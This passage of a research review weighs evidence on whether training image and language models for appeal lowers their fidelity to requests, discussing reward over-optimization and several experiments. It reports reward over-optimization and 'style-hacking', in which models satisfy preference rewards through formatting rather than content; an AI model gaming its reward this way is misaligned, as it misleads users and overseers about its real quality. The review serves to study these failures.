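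Variation between seeds matters most when the effect is small. Suppose the change in fidelity has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across runs that use the same reward but different seeds. A drop of 1 point in a single run is then weak evidence that the reward lowers fidelity. Averaging five runs reduces the standard error to 2/√5, or about 0.9 points, but the average drop would still have to be about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from chance.

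The plot against distance is necessary because one reward may move a model much further from its starting point than another in the same number of updates. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used this kind of plot in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They repeated most of their training setups with eight seeds, grouped the measurements from all seeds by KL divergence, and plotted the mean and spread of output quality in each group. To test for crowding out, an evaluator could draw this plot once for appeal and once for fidelity.

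### Why finished products can't settle it

Comparing products already on the market is much cheaper, but two biases distort the result in opposite directions. A company with more data and computing power can make its outputs both more attractive and more faithful to the request. Its popular system may therefore be more faithful than a rival's even if training for appeal reduced its fidelity somewhat.

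The other bias comes from how companies choose which models to release. Suppose there are 100 candidate models, 25 for each combination of high or low appeal and high or low fidelity, so that the two qualities are unrelated. Companies release all but the 25 that are low on both. Half of the 50 appealing models released are faithful, compared with all 25 of the unappealing ones. Appeal therefore seems to harm fidelity, even though training didn't link the two.

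A larger sample of products would not remove either bias. Statistical controls for size and training data would help with the first, but companies rarely publish enough detail.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization is one reason to expect crowding out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which raising an approximate reward lowers the true one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without collecting new human votes at every step. A large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and a second reward model learned from its choices. The researchers then trained a language model on the second model's scores and tracked both scores. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

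R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL.

Here R is the gain over the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. At a KL of about 55, the gain has fallen to zero, though the score used in training may still be rising.

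A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance in these experiments. It seems mainly to keep the model from moving as far along the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

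The curve describes overall preference, so it predicts a loss of fidelity only if the outputs the reward model overrates also fail to do what was asked. It predicts no loss if training stops early enough, or if the reward model remains accurate on the new outputs. Developers can improve its accuracy by collecting fresh votes on those outputs and retraining it. When Wolf and colleagues did this, over-optimization shrank with each round, but some remained after the fourth.

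### Two tasks and one reward

Fidelity could also fall when the reward model measures appeal perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their effort among several tasks. In their model, an employer might pay a fixed wage even with good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentives, because paying for the measured task can draw effort away from the others. For instance, teachers paid by test scores may put less effort into teaching what the tests leave out.

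In a simplified version, a worker puts effort a into looks and f into fidelity and receives w_a for each unit of the first and w_f for each unit of the second. The effort costs the worker

½a² + ½f² + c·a·f, with c between −1 and 1.

The worker chooses the most profitable combination, which gives

f = (w_f − c·w_a) / (1 − c²).

The sign of c determines what happens. Suppose w_f stays at 0.5 while the pay for looks doubles from 0.5 to 1.

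| How the tasks interact | Effort on fidelity before | Effort on fidelity after |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other harder (c = 0.5) | 0.33 | 0 |
| They are independent (c = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each makes the other easier (c = −0.5) | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The model therefore predicts crowding out only when the tasks compete. Even then, an employer can prevent it by also raising the pay for fidelity.

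An image generator has no effort to save, so the comparison is loose. The closest equivalent to c is whether the more attractive of its possible pictures for a prompt tend to be less faithful. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/λ), makes this precise. For light training, with a large λ,

change in average fidelity ≈ Cov(r, fidelity) / λ,

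where Cov is the covariance of the two scores across outputs for the same prompt.

Suppose a generator is equally likely to draw any of four pictures, with appeal scores of 10, 12, 14 and 16 and checklist scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The covariance between the two scores is −0.25. With λ = 10, training on appeal should lower the average checklist score from 0.700 to about 0.675. If the covariance were zero, light training would not change fidelity, and if it were positive, fidelity would rise. An evaluator can estimate the covariance before training by drawing a few dozen pictures per prompt and scoring each one for both appeal and fidelity to the checklist.

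The two explanations also predict different reactions from people. If tasks compete, people should like the new outputs more, even as fidelity falls. If the system over-optimizes the reward, the reward keeps rising but people eventually like the outputs less.

### One reward at a time

Ban and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this one for images. They trained two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, on a random sample of about 10,000 prompts from Arena's users. The generator drew 24 pictures for each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers tracked scores on 1,000 other prompts.

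| Starting model | Reward | Change in fidelity | Change in predicted appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv3 | about −14% | HPSv3 +33% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Checklist | +8% | No gain in HPSv3 or PickScore |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | −1.1% | Rose |
| FLUX.1-dev | Checklist | +6.8% | PickScore −2.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Checklist and PickScore | +10.5% | PickScore +3.5% |

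The Stable Diffusion runs lasted 1,000 steps and the FLUX runs 1,250. All changes are relative to the starting score. The percentages for HPSv3 and PickScore are hard to interpret because these scores have no natural zero, so a 33% gain on one isn't necessarily bigger than a 3.5% gain on the other. The 14% loss on the checklist score is meaningful because that score does have a natural zero.

That loss is the best evidence of crowding out in these experiments. HPSv3's annotators considered both how a picture looked and whether it matched the prompt, but the model trained on their votes evidently didn't reward matching enough to keep the generator following the prompt.

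The 1.1% loss is less certain. Ban and colleagues seem to have trained only once per reward, and a second training run could easily have shown a small gain instead. The extra seeds they report changed only how the finished models generated images. They also didn't plot results against how far training moved each model, so HPSv3 may have done more damage than PickScore only because it moved its model further.

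### The same models on other prompts

Ban and colleagues also scored the trained generators on *Arena-T2I Hard* and DPG-Bench, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. This is a better test of fidelity for the runs that used a checklist, because a different model, Qwen3.5-27B, had judged the pictures during training.

| Reward | Stable Diffusion: hard prompts | Stable Diffusion: DPG-Bench | FLUX: hard prompts | FLUX: DPG-Bench |
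|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.328 | 0.894 | 0.446 | 0.902 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.875 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.894 | 0.463 | 0.919 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.894 | 0.425 | 0.910 |
| Four preference rewards | 0.322 | 0.887 | 0.461 | 0.906 |
| Checklist and PickScore | 0.405 | 0.915 | 0.529 | 0.935 |

Training with HPSv3 again lowered Stable Diffusion's score on the hard prompts by 14%, so the drop doesn't depend on one judge or one set of prompts. The same reward raised FLUX's score on both tests. Of the eight runs that used only preference rewards, five raised fidelity on the hard prompts and three lowered it, though some of these changes are too small to matter. The claim in the paper's introduction that optimizing for aesthetics alone "often pushes faithfulness down" is stronger than this table supports.

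Tuning on PickScore seems to do almost no harm to fidelity. FLUX lost 1.1% on ordinary prompts but gained on both of the other tests, though these later scores probably come from a longer training run. Guo and colleagues likewise found that a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore followed unpopular requests about as often as the original.

It is unclear why HPSv3 hurt Stable Diffusion and not FLUX. The Stable Diffusion run had a small KL penalty and the FLUX run had none, which should have made FLUX more vulnerable. FLUX.1-dev had probably already had some tuning for appeal, so it may have had less fidelity left to lose. This could be tested easily by measuring the covariance between HPSv3 and the checklist score on each starting model.

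### More preference rewards didn't help

Combining several imperfect scorers did not clearly improve either of two image models in a test by Ban and colleagues. They trained the models on PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward-2.0, the last of which is meant to cover both looks and prompt-following, and weighted the four to balance their scales. Gemini 3 Flash then compared pictures from the trained and starting versions of Stable Diffusion on 1,000 prompts, considering both fidelity and overall quality. The trained version won 38.2% of the time. On FLUX it won 51.0%, practically a tie.

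Ban and colleagues blame an aesthetic bias that the four scorers share. But the ensemble lowered Stable Diffusion's checklist score on the hard prompts only from 0.328 to 0.322. That drop in fidelity is too small to explain losing more than 60% of comparisons. More likely, the pictures became worse in ways that the four scorers didn't detect.

The run on ImageReward alone fits this explanation even better. Its checklist score on the hard prompts barely changed, at 0.331, but it beat the starting model in only 32.8% of comparisons. Ban and colleagues suggest its pictures had visible artifacts. The pictures met about as many requirements as before but were worse overall, which is over-optimization with almost no crowding out.

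An evaluator who measured only overall preference would have confused the two problems, which need different remedies. A checklist reward would help restore missing objects but might do little about ugly artifacts.

### Rewarding both

The best results came from rewarding fidelity and appeal together, but the two scores have different scales. In the earlier example with four pictures, adding the raw scores gives the fourth picture the highest total, although it meets the fewest requirements.

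To prevent this, Ban and colleagues standardized each reward separately within the group of pictures for a prompt:

A = w_1 · (r_1 − μ_1)/σ_1 + w_2 · (r_2 − μ_2)/σ_2.

Here r_1 and r_2 are a picture's two scores, μ and σ are each score's mean and standard deviation within the group, and A determines how strongly training favors the picture. Both weights were 1.

| Picture | Appeal | Checklist | Raw sum | Standardized appeal | Standardized checklist | Sum of standardized scores |
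|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | −1.34 | 1.26 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.6 | 12.6 | −0.45 | −0.63 | −1.08 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 1.34 | −1.26 | 0.08 |

The third picture now wins because it is above average on both the checklist and appeal. In the raw sum, the checklist could separate two of these pictures by at most 0.4 points, while appeal could separate them by as much as 6.

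Multiplying the checklist score by about 14 would give the same ranking for this prompt. But the spread of each score differs from prompt to prompt and changes as the model improves, so a fixed multiplier that suits one group will be wrong for another. Standardizing each score separately adjusts for these differences automatically.

How much separate standardization helped in practice is less certain. Ban and colleagues trained one Stable Diffusion model with it and another on the plain sum. Gemini preferred the first in 51.3% of comparisons, which is nearly a tie. On fidelity, the plain sum won by 57.2% to 42.8%. The fidelity figures are rough because they come from a program that looked for a fidelity verdict in Gemini's written reasons and found none in 30% to 40% of cases.

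The plain sum could have led to higher fidelity than separate standardization if the checklist score had varied more than PickScore within each group, the reverse of the example above. The checklist would have dominated the plain sum, and standardizing would have given appeal more weight. Separate standardization keeps either score from dominating, but it doesn't always favor fidelity.

The content of the checklist mattered too. The model with questions written for each prompt won 62.1% of the fidelity comparisons against a version with 15 general questions, such as whether the key objects were present. A version that replaced PickScore with questions about aesthetics won 60.3% of the fidelity comparisons against the standard recipe but narrowly lost on looks. Ban and colleagues describe their recipe as a compromise and acknowledge that other versions followed prompts more closely.

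Surprisingly, training FLUX on the checklist and PickScore together raised fidelity by 10.5%, more than the 6.8% from the checklist alone. PickScore may have kept the pictures clear enough for objects to be recognized, which would amount to a negative c in the multitask model. With one run of each kind, chance could also explain the difference.

### What people preferred

Ban and colleagues had people compare pictures from the Stable Diffusion model trained on both rewards with those from six alternatives. The voters didn't know which model had made a picture or what Gemini had chosen, and they couldn't declare a tie. The combined model won 1,218 of 1,899 votes, or 64.1%.

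| Opponent | Votes | Combined model won |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 223 | 95.5% |
| Four preference rewards | 242 | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the generator's own best pictures | 211 | 64.9% |
| HPSv3 | 189 | 63.0% |
| PickScore | 274 | 56.2% |
| Starting model | 760 | 55.9% |

The easy win over ImageReward raises the combined model's overall win rate, which is 60.0% without it. The comparison with the starting model matters most for the claim that training improved the pictures, and the advantage there was modest (95% confidence interval roughly 52% to 59%). Most of the votes in that comparison came from a second round, which the researchers added because the first had been close.

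People and Gemini both preferred the combined model to each of its six opponents, which supports using Gemini for the overall comparisons. But people gave only one verdict per pair, so the evidence that fidelity rose still comes from models answering checklists. That evidence would be stronger if people had answered some of the same questions.

### Separate rewards in a larger system

*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to a larger generator. One reward model scores how well the picture matches the prompt, regardless of its beauty. It gives a low score to any picture that fails on the most important requirements, such as the right objects in the right number. Other reward models score aesthetics and portraits.

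After training, the system gained 78 points in Arena's text-to-image ranking, enough to beat its earlier version about 61% of the time. The report also describes better prompt-following, which shows that appeal and prompt-following can improve together. It doesn't show that the separate alignment reward was necessary, because it includes no comparison with a version trained on appeal alone.

The report also helps explain why votes between pictures contain so little information about fidelity. For one dataset, annotators had to choose the picture that matched the prompt better and consider looks only if both matched equally well. Strong generators usually satisfied the prompt, so most choices depended on texture and beauty. A reward model trained on such votes learns mostly about looks, even when the instructions put fidelity first.

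### Preference training for chat assistants

OpenAI trained its 2022 language model InstructGPT on written demonstrations and then on people's preferences. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people preferred its answers to those of much larger models without this training. OpenAI also reported that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a length limit, more often than GPT-3 did.

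That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preferences, because the demonstrations could account for much of the gain. GPT-3 had also been trained only to continue text, and it often didn't follow instructions at all. When failures are that common and obvious, votes strongly reward doing what the user asked. Current assistants fail less visibly, so a vote between two of their answers may depend more on style.

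*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an Nvidia model trained first to follow instructions and then on a reward model for human preferences. It reports that the second stage had a "negligible impact" on instruction-following scores. Instruction training, however, could lower scores for general appeal, which is one reason the developers put it first. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) attributes a similar drop in appeal to a reward that checked only whether responses met the stated constraints.

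*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports worse results from preference rewards. It trained a language model on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model, and tried prompts from several public datasets. With one set of varied prompts, the reward rose slowly while instruction-following and scientific reasoning got worse. The paper concluded that the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether an answer met complex constraints, and it left such prompts out of this stage. That explanation is plausible, since a closely related Skywork model did poorly on the constraint questions in *RewardBench 2*.

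None of these reports describes a full controlled experiment. The developers were building a product and mention such results to explain their choices, often without figures or repeated runs.

### When the preferred answer is the compliant one

Preference training doesn't have to reward appeal. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which the preferred answer meets every constraint in the request. They made the rejected answers by removing some constraints from the request, or reversing their meaning, before a model answered it. Lambert's pairs of goldfish poems follow the same idea.

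They trained two models with direct preference optimization on this data. They also developed a two-stage method that uses several rejected answers for each preferred one and then adds a reward from programs that check constraints. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the model met every constraint. CFBench tests a wider range of constraints than IFEval or IFBench.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
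|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.4 | 24.4 | 44 |
| After preference training | 78.1 | 35.2 | 45 |
| After the two-stage method | 87.0 | 44.2 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 68.3 | 22.1 | 29 |
| After preference training | 78.2 | 32.9 | 32 |
| After the two-stage method | 90.4 | 50.3 | 35 |

Preference training raised IFEval and IFBench scores by about 9 to 11 points but had little effect on CFBench. Much of the gain came from the data, since imitating the preferred answers alone raised Qwen's IFEval score to 75.8. Each result comes from a single run, but gains this large on two models make it unlikely that learning from pairs itself harms fidelity, and the effect depends instead on why one answer in each pair was preferred.

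The two-stage method also raised scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, from 7.4 to 7.5 for Qwen and from 6.3 to 7.1 for Tülu. At least on that measure, the models didn't become less appealing as they got better at following instructions.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the sources of the reward more directly. The researchers ranked answers by how well they met a checklist written for each request, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rankings. Training raised the model's scores on two tests of whether answers meet requirements, by 5.4% on FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate and 6.9% on InFoBench. Its score also rose by 6.4% on Arena-Hard, which measures overall preference. Other kinds of AI feedback, including reward models, gave mixed results.

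### The "style-hacking" analysis

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked inside models to see what preference training teaches them. They froze two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and attached a small adapter. They trained the adapter on preference pairs to strengthen or weaken features that a sparse autoencoder had identified in the network. Another model sorted the features by their descriptions into groups, including style (such as lists and punctuation) and alignment (such as honesty and safety).

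The adapter increased the share of active features related to style by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and reduced the share related to alignment by about half. To test whether these shifts mattered, the researchers switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the preference loss, which is lower when the model favors the preferred answers more strongly.

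| Adapter's changes | Loss, smaller model | Loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| All active | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Style accounted for most of the effect in both cases. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", meaning that the model satisfies the training objective more through presentation than through content.

The preference labels may have encouraged it. They came from the method behind ArmoRM, which strongly favored bold text in the formatting tests by Zhang and colleagues. An adapter that learned to favor formatting from these labels would have learned ArmoRM's preferences, which people don't necessarily share.

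The adapter also damaged the models badly. The larger model's score on grade-school math problems fell from 75.7% to zero, and its win rate in a test of overall answer quality fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. The same model scored 77.8% on the math problems after ordinary preference training, so the adapter is a poor stand-in for normal training. The sorting of features agreed only moderately with human labels.

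The study supports the idea that preference rewards can push a model toward style, which is one step in the argument for crowding out. Its main limitation is that it didn't test instruction-following, so it doesn't establish that the model then does less of what users ask.

### The gap for summaries

Controlled experiments on summaries have mostly measured preference. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of people. They argue that a reward model becomes inaccurate because it learned from the starting model's summaries and must then score summaries that differ from those.

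Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old votes, giving more weight to summaries that the current model would be likely to write. This raised their smallest model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. The large reward model judged every comparison. Nobody checked whether the posts supported the summaries' claims, so invented claims could have become more or less common.

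The preference-trained summarizers that Ye and colleagues tested were less consistent with their sources than the baselines, but nobody measured how consistency changed during training. A better test would be to save copies of a summarizer at several points in preference training, have each copy summarize the same few hundred posts, and run both a claim check and a coverage check on the summaries.

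### When fidelity fell, held or rose

The results vary with what the reward could detect. In POET, which is included in the table, adding an aesthetics reward made a prompt rewriter less faithful.

| Fidelity | Condition | Example | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | A preference reward alone, with a large gain in its own score | HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | One training run, and no fall on FLUX |
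| Fell | An aesthetics reward added to rewards for quality and alignment | POET's prompt rewriter | Models judged both qualities |
| Fell | A general reward model scoring prompts it couldn't judge reliably | *Rufus-Air* | No figures |
| Fell | Training on overall preferences between summaries | The models tested by Ye and colleagues | Automatic measure of consistency only |
| Held, or changed little | A preference reward with a smaller effect | PickScore on FLUX.1-dev | One training run, with small changes in both directions |
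| Held | Preference training after instruction training | *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | No figures |
| Rose | A checklist reward combined with an appeal reward | Both generators trained by Ban and colleagues | One training run each, with models judging fidelity |
| Rose | Pairs in which the preferred answer meets the constraints | *STAIF* | Single runs, with little change on CFBench |
| Rose | Preference training of a model that often ignored instructions | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 | Demonstrations may explain much of the gain |
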